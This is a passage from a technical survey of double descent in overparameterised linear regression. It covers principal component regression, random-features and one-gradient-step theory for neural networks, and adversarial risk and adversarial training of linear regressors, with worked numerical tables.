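If the analyst of the building keeps 19 components instead of 20, the fit loses one latent direction and about 5 per cent of the signal variance, however many thermometers there are. Keeping a 21st component, which is mostly noise, adds about σ²/(nŝ) to the variance. At γ = 10 the noise eigenvalues ŝ lie between about 4.7 and 17.3, so with 400 data points the increase is less than a thousandth of σ². Near γ = 1 some noise eigenvalues are close to zero, and including those components makes the variance enormous. It is therefore worse to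 keep too few components than too many when γ is far above the threshold, but the reverse is true close to it.

If the signal does not lie in a few directions, the best number can be all of them. Xu and Hsu (2019), in *On the number of variables to use in principal component regression*, studied normally distributed features whose covariance has eigenvalues j^(−κ) and gave every direction a random coefficient with variance 1. They assumed that the analyst knows the covariance, so there are no estimated components, and that the response has no noise. When the number of retained components m is below n, the test error is

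L_m · n/(n − m),

where L_m is the total variance of the components left out. The first factor falls with m and the second rises, which gives the classical U. When m exceeds n, the fit is the minimum-norm interpolator on the m retained components, and the error can fall again.

In Xu and Hsu's illustration, n is 300, p is 1,000 and κ is 1. The formula's minimum error is 3.4, at about 87 components, while the interpolator on all 1,000 has an error of about 2.1. They proved that, without noise, keeping all the components gives a lower error than keeping any number m below n, for any positive κ. With enough noise it is best to keep almost no components, and with moderate noise the best choice depends on how fast the eigenvalues fall. Every direction in their model carries some signal, so any truncation discards some of it. In the building example, the latent space model has 3,980 directions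 that carry no signal.

### What happens to the peak

Gedon, Ribeiro and Schön (2024), in *No Double Descent in Principal Component Regression*, generated data from x = Wz + u and y = θᵀz + ξ, kept d fixed while n and p grew, and estimated the components from the same sample as the regression. For retained components v₁, …, v_m with sample eigenvalues ŝ₁, …, ŝ_m, the variance of the fit is

(σ²/n) · (v₁ᵀΣv₁/ŝ₁ + … + v_mᵀΣv_m/ŝ_m).

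Each term in the variance compares how much new data vary along a component with how much the training data did. Gedon and colleagues showed that, in the limit, the components that correspond to latent directions contribute a bounded amount at every γ, and the noise components contribute an integral of 1/ŝ over the retained noise eigenvalues. If m is at most d, no noise eigenvalues are retained, so the variance cannot diverge at γ = 1. Their main experiment has ten latent variables and compares retaining 8, 10, 50 and p − 40 components with regression on all the features.

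Regression on principal components avoids the peak only if m, the number of components kept, stays small. For isotropic features, Green and Romanov found that the peak survives if the analyst keeps a large fixed fraction of the components and shrinks or vanishes for smaller fractions. Truncation also doesn't help if the regression step has too few measurements. Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, reconstructed maps of sea surface temperature from the maps' 100 leading components and a limited number of sensors. Without a penalty, the error spiked at around 100 sensors.

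### Exact risk with estimated components

Green and Romanov derived the limiting risk for general covariance matrices, with n, p and possibly m growing in proportion. The case of a single spike shows how the estimated components enter. Let the large eigenvalue be s, let β lie along the spike, and let B be the fraction of β's squared length that falls outside the retained components. The bias is then

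‖β‖² · (B + (s − 1)B²).

The fit misses the part of β outside the retained components, which has squared length B‖β‖². If the features had variance 1 in every direction, the resulting error would also be B‖β‖². But the missed part has a component of length B‖β‖ along the spike, where the features have an additional variance of s − 1.

B is positive even when m equals the number of spikes, because sample components point only approximately in the true directions. The noise components make up some of the difference. Each of them is almost perpendicular to the spike, but a large group of them together contains a noticeable part of it. Green and Romanov therefore warn against the common habit of cutting off the components where the sample eigenvalues level out. For estimating β, the best rule is to keep the leading component and every other one whose sample eigenvalue exceeds

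s(γ + s − 1)/(Rs + s − 1), with R = ‖β‖²/σ².

This rule follows from Green and Romanov's formulas for bias and variance, although their paper omits the s that multiplies R. With s = 41 and γ = 2, noise components are worth keeping only if R is above about 6.2. In the latent space model R is always below 1, because the noise in the features leaves part of the response unexplained, so at these values the rule is to keep only the leading component. The best number of components for predicting at new points is generally different, and Green and Romanov compute it numerically.

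They did so for the latent space model itself, with 400 data points and 20 latent variables. Risk is lowest as p goes to infinity, as it is for the interpolator. Once p is large enough, the best number of components is exactly d. At large but finite p, regression on the best number of components also predicts better than ridge regression with any nonnegative penalty.

The table gives total test errors for these sizes with r = 1, μ = 1 and response noise variance σ_ξ² = 0.25. The errors for 20 estimated components come from applying the single-spike formulas to each latent direction, which is accurate to about the digits shown. The last column gives the error when the analyst knows W and regresses on the 20 true directions.

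| γ = p/n | Interpolator (least squares for γ < 1) | Best ridge | 20 estimated components | 20 true directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Principal component regression has lower error than both rivals in every row, and its error has no peak. Its advantage over the interpolator is largest near the threshold and small at γ = 10, where the noise directions add little to the interpolator's error. Even without the peak, the error in the last two columns falls as features are added.

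### The limit of infinitely many features

In the limit p → ∞ with n and d fixed, an analyst who knows W can recover the latent variables z exactly, because (d/μp)Wᵀx tends to z. Regression on the d true directions then becomes ordinary least squares on z, with excess risk σ_ξ²d/(n − d). With 20 data points per latent variable, the excess risk is 0.0526σ_ξ².

It is tempting to expect the same of regression on d estimated components, but they lead to a different limit. XXᵀ/p tends to (μ/d)ZZᵀ + I. The top d eigenvectors of this n × n matrix span the columns of Z, and the other n − d are perpendicular to them. The inner products of a new point with the training points, divided by p, tend to (μ/d)Zz₀, which lies in the span of the top d. The remaining components contribute nothing to the prediction, so every m from d to n gives the same limit. At m = n the method is the interpolator, which in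 this limit is a ridge regression on z with penalty d/μ. The excess risks for r = 1 and μ = 1 are:

| Response noise variance σ_ξ² | True directions | Estimated components, or interpolator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0026 |
| 0.25 | 0.0132 | 0.0144 |
| 1 | 0.0526 | 0.0499 |
| 4 | 0.211 | 0.192 |

Knowing the directions is better when the noise variance of the response is below about 0.49 and worse when it is above. Least squares on z does not shrink its coefficients, and some shrinkage helps when the response is noisy.

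The shrinkage comes from using the same data points to estimate the components and to fit the regression. The components adapt to the noise in the training features, so a training point's score is about 5 per cent larger than the score of a new point with the same latent variables. Coefficients fitted to the inflated scores are too small for new points by the same proportion.

An analyst can avoid this by using additional feature vectors without responses. In *No double descent in PCA*, Gedon (2023) learned the components from a separate unlabelled set and used the labelled data only for the regression. In the limit of infinitely many features, the scores of labelled and new points are the same invertible linear function of z, so the regression is exactly least squares on z. The separate set needs only d data points for this, even though components estimated from so few are far from the true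 directions. At finite p, the size of the separate set matters because feature noise affects the scores.

### When some of the signal lies elsewhere

Real coefficient vectors seldom lie entirely in the retained subspace, and principal component regression loses whatever lies outside it. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Principal Component Regression*, first circulated in 2025, propose a correction. They split the data into halves and run principal component regression on the first, which gives a coefficient vector b₀. On the second half they minimise

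(sum of squared errors) + λ‖b − b₀‖²,

over all p coefficients. They then exchange the halves, repeat both steps and average the two results. A large λ leaves the first estimate almost unchanged. A small one lets the second half move the coefficients in directions that the components left out. Without the split, the first fit might already reproduce the training responses and leave no error for the second step to correct.

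Wu and colleagues derived the limiting risk for a spiked covariance matrix and a known strong subspace. The bias is proportional to 1 − κ, where κ is the fraction of the squared length of β that lies in the subspace, so it vanishes when β lies entirely in the subspace. In their simulations the calibrated method did about as well as plain principal component regression when κ was close to 1, and its risk rose much more slowly than that of the plain method as κ fell.

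They also tested the calibrated method on five public data sets, after expanding the features until they outnumbered the data points. It had the lowest prediction error of ten methods on four of the data sets and came within 0.01 of the lowest on the fifth. They also used features from pretrained vision models to classify images, with fewer than 500 labelled examples, a fifth of them deliberately mislabelled. With features from the largest model, the calibrated method reached 96.3 per cent accuracy, against 92.3 for regression on eight components and 93.2 for logistic regression on all the features.

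The gain should depend on γ. A sample of n points spans only n of the p dimensions, so if the remaining signal spreads evenly over the weak directions, these methods can recover at most about n/p = 1/γ of its variance, or a tenth at γ = 10.

### Does double descent come from counting parameters?

Because the interpolator is principal component regression with n components, the number of features is a doubtful measure of its complexity. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) develops this point into a general criticism of double descent. Up to p = n, each added feature adds a coefficient to fit. Beyond n, the regression still fits n coefficients, and additional features only change the n components. In the usual plot, both kinds of growth share one axis, and the switch between them occurs exactly at the peak.

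Curth and colleagues repeated the handwritten-digit experiment of Belkin and colleagues, varying the number of fitted components and the number of excess features separately. Test error followed the usual U-shaped curve as they added components with the excess features held constant, and it fell and levelled off as they added excess features with the components held constant. By changing when they switched between adding components and adding excess features, they could move the peak in test error, remove it or produce several. In some cases, test error fell a second time even though the models never fit the training data exactly.

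They also proposed a better way to count parameters. A linear fit predicts at any point with a weighted sum of the training responses. Their effective number of parameters is n times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the inputs where the fit is evaluated. At the training inputs, it equals p for ordinary least squares and n for every interpolator. At new inputs, it falls as features are added beyond the interpolation threshold. When they plotted test error against the count at new inputs, the descending branch folded back and the curves were U-shaped again.

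*On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* reaches a related conclusion by studying added noise. Adding pure-noise features or pure-noise data points produces double descent, but the added features seem to favour complex models, while the added data points seem to favour simple ones. The paper attributes both results to the shrinkage that the noise causes, not to model complexity.

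The latent space model allows a direct check. There the average sum of squared weights is D/(n − D), the ratio of variance to σ² in the exact formula. For 400 data points, 20 latent variables and no response noise:

| Features p | Effective parameters at new points | Total test error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 400 | 0.18 |
| 440 | about 4,000 | 0.48 |
| 800 | 419 | 0.051 |
| 4,000 | 63 | 0.0081 |
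| 40,000 | 23 | 0.0031 |

The effective count is very large at the peak, and the interpolator on 40,000 features is hardly more complex by this measure than a regression on 20. Curth and colleagues are right that nothing here contradicts the classical trade-off between bias and variance for a given set of features. But the effective count does not determine the error. Fits with 200 and 800 features have nearly the same count, yet the fit with 800 has less than a third of the error. The errors of the fits with 20 and 40,000 features differ by a factor of about 170, despite their similar counts.

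Curth and colleagues saw the same thing in the digit experiment, where more excess features lowered the whole U and shifted it to the left. They describe this as an improvement in the components' quality. In the latent space model, the components improve because every new feature is another measurement of z.

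## From the linear model to neural networks, 2019 to 2026

Large neural networks prompted the study of interpolation, but a network's output is not linear in its weights, and training changes its features. Hastie and colleagues first approximate the trained network by a linear regression on fixed features, and then replace those features with normal variables that have the same covariance matrix.

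### Training that barely moves the weights

Let f(z; ω) be the output of a network with weights ω at input z, and let ω₀ be the random weights at which training starts. Suppose the output is close to zero at the start and training changes the weights only by a small vector β. Then

f(z; ω₀ + β) ≈ ∇f(z; ω₀)ᵀβ,

where ∇f is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The right side is a linear regression with one feature per weight. The features x = ∇f(z; ω₀) depend on the input in a nonlinear way, but training does not change them. Gradient descent therefore leads to the minimum-norm interpolator, as in any linear regression that starts from zero.

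Whether the weights stay close to their starting values depends on how the network scales its output. Suppose a network has 10,000 neurons that each contribute a number of order 1, and it divides their sum by 100, the square root of the number of neurons. If each output weight moves by 0.01 in a helpful direction, the output can change by 10,000 × 0.01/100 = 1, which is enough to fit an ordinary response. Researchers call training with such small weight changes lazy training. If the network divides the sum by 10,000 instead, the same movement changes the output by only 0.01, so the weights have to move much further and the linear approximation breaks down.

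The second step relies on universality, the hypothesis that the test error depends on the features only through their covariances. Hastie and colleagues do not expect it to hold for every network and data distribution. Universality is easiest to examine in a network where the first step needs no approximation.

### A random layer as a set of noisy measurements

Consider a network with one hidden layer that trains only its output weights. Its features are

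x_j = φ(w_jᵀz),

where z holds d independent standard normal inputs, w_j is a fixed random vector of length about 1, and φ is the activation function, for example the ReLU, max(t, 0). This is the random features model. It is exactly linear in the weights that change.

For a standard normal variable G, write

φ(t) = a₀ + a₁t + a⋆h(t),

with a₀ = E[φ(G)] and a₁ = E[Gφ(G)], and choose a⋆ so that h(G) has variance 1. The remainder h(G) then has mean zero and is uncorrelated with G. Each feature therefore consists of a constant, a linear reading of the input, and a remainder that is uncorrelated with every linear function of z. Replacing the remainder by independent normal noise u_j gives

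x_j = a₀ + a₁w_jᵀz + a⋆u_j.

Dropping the constant and dividing by a⋆ gives the latent space model with feature signal-to-noise ratio μ = a₁²/a⋆². The nonlinear part of the activation function acts as the feature noise. The columns of a random W are only approximately perpendicular, but the approximation improves as p/d grows.

The table gives μ for four activation functions. The last column uses the earlier limit of infinitely many features, for a response θᵀz with variance 1, no noise and 20 data points per input.

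| φ(t) | a₁² | a⋆² | μ | Total test error in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh t | 0.367 | 0.027 | 13.4 | 0.00002 |
| ReLU | 0.25 | 0.091 | 2.75 | 0.0004 |
| t³ | 9 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.0012 |
| \|t\| | 0 | 0.363 | 0 | 1 |

The absolute value function has no linear part, so its features carry no linear information about the input and the fit does no better than predicting zero. For the ReLU, the formulas give a total test error of about 0.019 with twice as many features as data points and 0.0024 with ten times as many.

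In a network, unlike in the thermometer example, the analyst can see z, because it is the input. The response in this example is an exact linear function of the d raw inputs, so ordinary least squares on them would have no error. As in the earlier limit, widening the random layer only brings the network closer to a ridge regression on its input. The model thus explains why a very wide random layer does little harm, but in this setting the layer gives no advantage over plain linear regression.

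### When the replacement is exact

The remainders of two neurons are nearly uncorrelated, because their covariance is a sum of powers of w_jᵀw_k starting with the square, which is about 1/d for random vectors in d dimensions. But the remainders are far from independent. If φ is quadratic, the first 2d features determine z up to sign, and hence all the other features. So it is not obvious that independent noise can replace the remainders.

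Hastie and colleagues proved that for a purely nonlinear φ, meaning one with a₀ = a₁ = 0, the limiting bias and variance are exactly those of isotropic features. They let n, p and d grow in proportion, then sent the ridge penalty to zero, and they took the response to be linear in the features x with randomly directed coefficients. In simulations with 200 data points and a shifted absolute value as φ, the variance followed the same curve whether d was 100, 200, 300 or 400. The theorem is a real test of universality, but it covers only the case μ = 0, in which the covariance matrix has no spike.

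Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, treated the general case. Their inputs are uniform on a sphere, and the response is the sum of a linear function of the input, a random nonlinear function and noise. They derived the exact test error of ridge regression on the random features for any fixed positive penalty. They also proved that, when the response is linear in the input, replacing the remainder with independent normal noise leaves the limiting error unchanged. Simulations of the normal model with 100 inputs, 300 data points and the constants of the ReLU matched the formula closely. They conjecture that letting the penalty go to zero in the formula gives the correct test error for the interpolator.

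The random features network behaves as the latent space model predicts. Its error peaks where the number of features equals the number of data points, and in Mei and Montanari's plots the error is lowest for the widest networks, whether the penalty is zero or optimal. They find a peak in the bias as well as in the variance, because the part of the response that the features leave unexplained is a deterministic function of the input, and its effect on the fit therefore counts as bias. In the latent space model this part is random, so its effect counts as variance.

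They also find a critical signal-to-noise ratio in the response, above which a very wide network does best with a vanishing penalty. Their expression for this ratio contains square roots and n/d, but it simplifies exactly to μ. This is the condition r²/σ_ξ² = μ from the ridge analysis, with the nonlinear part of the response counted as noise. For the ReLU the critical value is 2.75. In their ReLU plots, a vanishing penalty is best when the ratio is 5 and a positive penalty is best when it is 1/10. (Their formal proposition swaps the cases above and below the critical ratio, but the surrounding text has them right.)

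Other researchers have proved versions of this replacement under the name Gaussian equivalence. *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features* (2020) gives the general statement, which requires the first-layer weight vectors to be nearly perpendicular to each other. Two neurons with the same weights, for instance, have identical remainders, which do not average out as independent noise does. *Dyson Equation for Correlated Linearizations and Test Error of Random Features Regression* (2023) reports that later work extended the result from ridge regression to other loss functions, to several random layers in sequence, and to sizes that do not grow in proportion. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) lists the equivalence only as a conjecture for inputs whose covariance is not the identity.

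The equivalence has limits even for random weights. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) studies problems whose size grows like d² instead of d, where the fully normal replacement can fail, and proposes one that is normal only after conditioning on part of the input. This matters for the example used so far, which has 20 latent variables and 400 data points, so n = d². Its figures are accurate for the latent space model, but a better example for a random ReLU layer is something like 1,000 inputs and 20,000 data points.

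### Spikes that a gradient step creates

In the models discussed so far, the first-layer weights stay random. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, studied the effect of a single gradient descent step on those weights. Their inputs are isotropic, so they contain no spike. They hold the output weights at their random starting values, take one step on the first layer, and then fit new output weights by ridge regression on fresh data.

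In the gradient for neuron j, data point i contributes y_i φ′(w_jᵀz_i) z_i, multiplied by the neuron's output weight. To a first approximation, φ′ can be replaced by its average, a₁. Every neuron then moves along the same vector, the sum of the y_i z_i, and only the distance differs. This vector estimates the direction in which the response varies linearly with the input. Ba and colleagues proved that the rest of the gradient is negligible for large n, so the step adds a rank-one matrix to the weights.

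The added matrix stands out from the random weights only if the step is large enough. Suppose a tanh network has two neurons and four data points per input dimension, and the response is the ReLU of the input's projection onto one direction, without noise. By the paper's formula, the step size must then exceed about 3.2 (in the paper's units). At a step size of 8, the cosine of the angle between the leading direction of the weights and the true direction is about 0.76.

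Ba and colleagues distinguish two ranges of step size. If the step size stays constant as the network grows, each weight changes by much less than its starting value. A fit on the new features then predicts better than one on the random features at every ratio of data to inputs, if the activation function and the response both have a linear part. But Gaussian equivalence still holds for the new features, at least for odd activation functions, so the fit can learn only the linear part of the response. In the ReLU example, the nonlinear part makes up 27 per cent of the response's variance, and a fit on either set of features leaves at least that much unexplained when n, p and d grow in proportion.

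If the step size grows like the square root of the number of neurons, the changes are as large as the starting weights. Ba and colleagues proved that for certain responses the fit then beats this lower limit. After such a step, neuron j computes roughly φ(w_jᵀz + c_j s), where s is the input's component along the learned direction. Because c_j varies from neuron to neuron, the features include many different nonlinear functions of s, which the output weights can combine to fit a nonlinear response. *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024) makes this precise with an equivalent model that is linear in the input except along the spike.

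The number of spikes depends on the step size. *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (2023) lets the step grow as n^α. For α between 0 and 1/4, the feature matrix gains one spike, aligned with s. Between 1/4 and 1/3 it gains a second, aligned with s², and between 1/3 and 3/8 a third, aligned with s³. The result resembles a latent space model whose hidden variables are s and its powers, except that here the training responses determine those variables.

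However, *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (2023) notes that after a moderate step the network has a spike but remains in the linear regime. Treating the trained weights as random weights plus a spike also needs justification, because the trained weights depend on the data. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features* (2024) proves that this description is accurate when the number of data points in the first step grows faster than d^(1+ε) for some positive ε. The true direction can then replace the estimated one.

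*Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) finds that when the inputs themselves have a spike, the first gradient has approximate rank one or two, depending mainly on the size of that spike. One possible direction comes from the correlation between the inputs and the errors of the fit, and the other is the high-variance direction of the inputs. The first direction is weaker in ReLU networks than in networks with smooth activation functions. A network can therefore acquire a spike that reflects the structure of the inputs more than the task.

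### Linear networks trained on spiked data

A linear network has several layers of weights but no activation function. It can represent only linear functions, but its training is nonlinear because the weight matrices are multiplied together. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) studies a two-layer linear network on inputs with a single spike. The covariance matrix is I + hvvᵀ, scaled so that the background variance is 1. The response is βᵀx without noise, where β has length 1. The alignment A is the cosine of the angle between β and the spike direction v.

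If the starting weights are very small, training has two phases. In the first, the network's coefficient vector grows along Σβ, the covariance between the inputs and the response. In one simulation, h is 20 and A is 0.3, so β is mostly perpendicular to the spike. But Σ multiplies the component along the spike by 21, so the cosine between Σβ and v is 0.99. The network therefore learns a coefficient vector almost parallel to the spike, which removes about 71 per cent of the initial loss. In the second phase, the vector turns towards β as the network learns along a perpendicular direction, which takes longer because the inputs vary little in that direction.

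The duration of the first phase is inversely proportional to the length of Σβ, so a spike that is stronger or better aligned with β shortens it. The second phase disappears if the data have no spike, or if β is parallel or perpendicular to it. In the latent space model, Σβ is always parallel to β because all the large eigenvalues are equal, so the first phase would be enough. Watanabe and colleagues derived the phases for unlimited data and a fixed number of inputs.

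For limited data, with γ = p/n above 1, they used the fact that such a network ends close to the minimum-norm interpolator. Its limiting error is

(1 − 1/γ)·[1 − A²(1 − (1 + h)/(1 + h/γ)²)].

This is a special case of the exact formulas for the interpolator with a general covariance matrix. With h = 20 and γ = 3, the error is 67 per cent of the response's variance for A = 0, 22 per cent for A = 0.3, 9 per cent for A = 0.5 and 1 per cent for A = 1. Simulations with 3,000 inputs agreed with the formula. The spike has a fixed size here, so the error returns to that of predicting zero as γ grows, whereas in the latent space model the spike grows with p.

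The second layer changes the path of training but not its end point. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, found something similar for deeper networks. They took one gradient step in a very wide linear network, then ran ridge regression on the features of one of its layers. The step adds a rank-one term, aligned with the responses, to the matrix of inner products between data points. For layer ℓ, the size of this term is proportional to 1² + 2² + … + ℓ², which is 1 for the first layer, 14 for the third and 385 for the tenth.

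The resulting fit is the original ridge fit multiplied by a constant of at least 1. The network therefore produces by itself the kind of inflation that Freeman proposed for the interpolator. When the penalty is zero, the constant is exactly 1, so learning features in this way leaves an interpolator unchanged.

Inflation restores signal that a positive penalty removed, but it also amplifies noise. Bhandarkar and Hanin proved that no combination of penalty and step size beats the best ridge fit on the original features when the data are isotropic or the spike is perpendicular to the coefficients, but that some combinations can when the spike is aligned with them. The result depends on q, the squared coefficient along the spike divided by the noise variance. For γ = 5 features per data point and h = 10, their proof guarantees an advantage when q is between about 0.13 and 0.48. As the spike becomes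 stronger, the upper end of this range goes to infinity and the lower end falls towards 1/(γ − 1)², or about 0.06 here. The comparison excludes ridge fits with negative penalties, which can also undo excess shrinkage.

### What fixed features cannot learn

The strongest objection to using the latent space model for neural networks concerns functions that networks learn by moving their weights. Mei and Montanari cite a theorem that an infinitely wide random layer with isotropic inputs of dimension d can learn only the linear part of the response when the number of data points is well between d and d². When d is 1,000, learning even a quadratic function of a single direction would take on the order of a million data points. A network trained with large first gradient steps can learn some nonlinear functions of one direction from a number of data points proportional to d. No choice of covariance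 matrix for fixed random features of isotropic inputs explains this advantage, because it comes from features that depend on the responses.

A related objection is that the latent space model assumes the data already has the informative high-variance directions that a network has to find. With isotropic inputs, such directions can arise only through training. *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (2026) describes this as a change in the kernel, the function that measures similarity between inputs. A training step on the first layer raises the weight of functions aligned with the response, by an amount that depends on the step size.

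Hastie and colleagues acknowledge that the correspondence between linear models and neural networks holds only for lazy training. The features in their models "are not learned, but observed", and they expect that learning the features could change how an interpolator behaves. They reply to sceptics that linear models are more than an analogy, because the linear approximation is accurate for some networks.

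A broader defence is that the model isolates one mechanism, the averaging of many noisy features, and gives the resulting error exactly. This account does not depend on where the features came from. For example, Ba and colleagues could still calculate the output layer's error from an equivalent linear model after a gradient step of constant size. The prediction remained accurate in simulations through the early phase of a 50-step run, but it can fail after longer training. They also cite other researchers' numerical evidence that the equivalence holds for the features of some pretrained networks. In those cases the linear theory describes how well the last layer predicts, but not how the earlier layers came to produce useful features.

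## Robustness and synthetic data studied with the model, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, researchers have used the latent space model, and spiked covariance matrices more generally, to study cases that ordinary test error does not cover, in which new inputs are altered or some training responses are synthetic.

### The error after the worst small change

An accurate image classifier can fail when someone makes a very small, carefully chosen change to an image. Linear regression has the same weakness, and the resulting error has a simple formula. Suppose an adversary knows the fitted coefficients β̂ and can add a change Δ of size at most δ to a new input x₀. The adversarial risk is the expected squared error when the adversary picks the Δ that makes the error largest.

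The result depends on how one measures the size of Δ. Bounding its Euclidean length limits the total change, while bounding its largest coordinate in absolute value by δ lets the adversary move every feature by up to δ at once.

The change moves the prediction by Δᵀβ̂. Under the Euclidean limit, the adversary does best to move along β̂, which shifts the prediction by δ‖β̂‖. Under the coordinate limit, the adversary moves each feature by δ in the direction given by the sign of its coefficient. This shifts the prediction by δ‖β̂‖₁, where ‖β̂‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. Mathematicians call the norm that appears in each case the dual of the norm that limits the change. Write N for it. The adversary picks the sign that adds to the existing error e, so the error grows from |e| to |e| + δN. If x and y are jointly normal, squaring and averaging gives

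adversarial risk = T + 2√(2/π)·δN√T + δ²N²,

where T is the total test error. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, prove for any distribution that the adversarial risk lies between one and two times T + δ²N². To see how it changes with the number of features, one therefore needs only the test error and the size of the coefficients.

With p thermometers in one room, the best prediction is close to the average reading. An adversary who can move every reading by δ can move the average by δ, however many thermometers there are. An adversary with a Euclidean budget of δ can move all the readings by only δ/√p each, which moves the average by δ/√p. Adding thermometers protects against the second adversary but not the first. Ribeiro and Schön use almost the same example, adapted from an argument by Tsipras and co-workers that accuracy and robustness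 can conflict.

### Two adversaries in the latent space model

The interpolator's coefficients also contain fitted noise. Ribeiro and Schön extend the asymptotic formulas of Hastie and colleagues to the length of β̂. In terms of the effective penalty λ* and the retained share f of a latent direction, the result for p > n is

‖β̂‖² ≈ f‖β‖² + σ²/λ*.

Both terms shrink roughly as 1/p once p is large, so the Euclidean length ‖β̂‖ falls as 1/√p. If the latent variables load randomly on the features, the coefficients look like draws from a normal distribution, and the sum of their absolute values, ‖β̂‖₁, is about 0.8√p‖β̂‖. The two factors of √p cancel, so this sum tends to a constant.

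Ribeiro and Schön simulated the model with 20 latent variables, 200 data points, σ_ξ² = 0.1 and δ = 0.1. They also rescaled the inputs, because the size of δ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the inputs. Dividing the inputs by √p keeps the typical length of x constant as p grows, and dividing by √(log p) keeps its typical largest coordinate constant. Each scaling multiplies the interpolator's coefficients by the number that divides the inputs, so its predictions stay the same. Under both scalings, the Euclidean adversarial risk fell throughout the overparameterised regime and went below its values for p < n. The coordinate-wise risk grew linearly with p under the √p scaling and stayed almost constant under the √(log p) scaling.

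The formulas above reproduce this pattern. For the same settings, with r = 1 and μ = 1, they give:

| γ = p/n | Total test error | Euclidean, inputs ÷ √p | Coordinate-wise, inputs ÷ √p | Euclidean, inputs ÷ √(log p) | Coordinate-wise, inputs ÷ √(log p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.59 | 29 | 0.70 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.78 | 190 | 0.42 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 1.06 | 300 | 0.21 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.92 | 520 | 0.17 | 2.9 |
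| 100 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 4,700 | 0.13 | 3.3 |

Always predicting zero has an adversarial risk of 1.1, because no adversary can change a constant prediction. The interpolator does better than this against the Euclidean adversary at large γ. Against the coordinate-wise adversary it does worse in every row, although its ordinary test error falls by more than three quarters from the first row to the last.

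The linear growth comes from how the inputs are scaled. Dividing them by √p and keeping δ fixed is equivalent to leaving them unscaled and giving the adversary a budget of δ√p. With 2,000 features, the adversary can move every reading by 4.5, about three times the standard deviation of a reading. With 20,000 features, the limit is ten standard deviations, which is no longer a small change. Ribeiro and Schön point out that influential examples of brittleness in high dimensions combine a coordinate-wise attack with a Euclidean scaling in this way, often without acknowledgement. If the budget is scaled to the largest coordinate instead, the risk grows only with log p.

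A Euclidean adversary can also exploit fitted noise that does little harm to ordinary predictions. It can deliberately move an input along the coefficients that fit the training noise, whereas a new input varies along them only at random. With inputs divided by √p, the signal contributes about 18 to the squared length of the coefficients at every γ above 2, while fitted noise contributes 54 at γ = 2 and 19 at γ = 100. The noise contribution cannot fall much further, because it approaches about σ_ξ²(n − d) as the number of features goes to infinity.

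It therefore grows with the sample size. In that limit, raising n from 200 to 2,000 lowers the ordinary test error from 0.12 to 0.10 but raises the Euclidean adversarial risk from 0.81 to about 3.0. Ribeiro and Schön found that extra data has the same effect for isotropic features, again with inputs of constant length.

In the isotropic model, the Euclidean adversarial risk can fall as γ grows while the ordinary risk rises, as in their example with r² = 2, σ² = 1 and δ = 2. There the coefficients shrink because the interpolator loses the signal, and smaller coefficients limit how much an adversary can change the prediction by perturbing the inputs. In the latent space model the coefficients shrink without the interpolator losing the signal, so accuracy and Euclidean robustness improve together.

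### Training against the adversary

A natural defence is adversarial training, which chooses the coefficients to minimise the error after the worst change to each training input. For linear regression this means minimising

(1/n) Σ (|y_i − x_iᵀb| + δN(b))²,

where N(b) is the dual norm of b. The expression is convex, so standard software can find its minimum. It resembles ridge regression for Euclidean changes and the lasso for coordinate-wise ones, but it behaves differently when δ is small.

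Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, compared ridge regression, the lasso and adversarial training on the latent space model with 20 latent variables, 60 data points, 200 features and σ_ξ = 0.1. The training error of ridge regression and the lasso fell gradually towards zero as the penalty shrank. Under adversarial training, it dropped abruptly to zero while δ was still well above zero.

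A single data point with features (1, 2) and response 5 shows the reason. The best coefficients under a Euclidean limit are a multiple t of (1, 2), and the quantity to minimise is the square of

|5 − 5t| + δ√5·t.

Between t = 0 and t = 1, the expression has slope δ√5 − 5. If δ is below √5, it falls until t = 1, where the fit interpolates. If δ is above √5, it rises, and the best choice is t = 0. The solution therefore jumps from t = 1 to t = 0 as δ increases past √5, the length of the input. In ridge regression, the solution moves gradually because the penalty is smooth.

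Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, found the exact threshold for any data set whose n feature vectors are linearly independent. Write the minimum-norm interpolator as β̂ = a₁x₁ + … + a_nx_n. For Euclidean changes it solves the adversarial training problem exactly when

δ ≤ ‖β̂‖/(n·max|a_i|).

So the interpolator, although computed without considering adversaries, protects the training points as well as possible against every change below this size. The corresponding result for coordinate-wise changes involves the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients.

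They tested the result on synthetic models, including the latent space model with one latent variable and σ_ξ = 1, and on a medical and a genetic data set. The jump occurred at the predicted threshold every time. As p/n increased, the threshold grew relative to the typical input length. In the latent space model this growth must level off, because the threshold and the typical input length both increase as √p when p is far above n. With 60 data points and r = 1, the formula implies that the threshold levels off at about 4 per cent of the typical input length.

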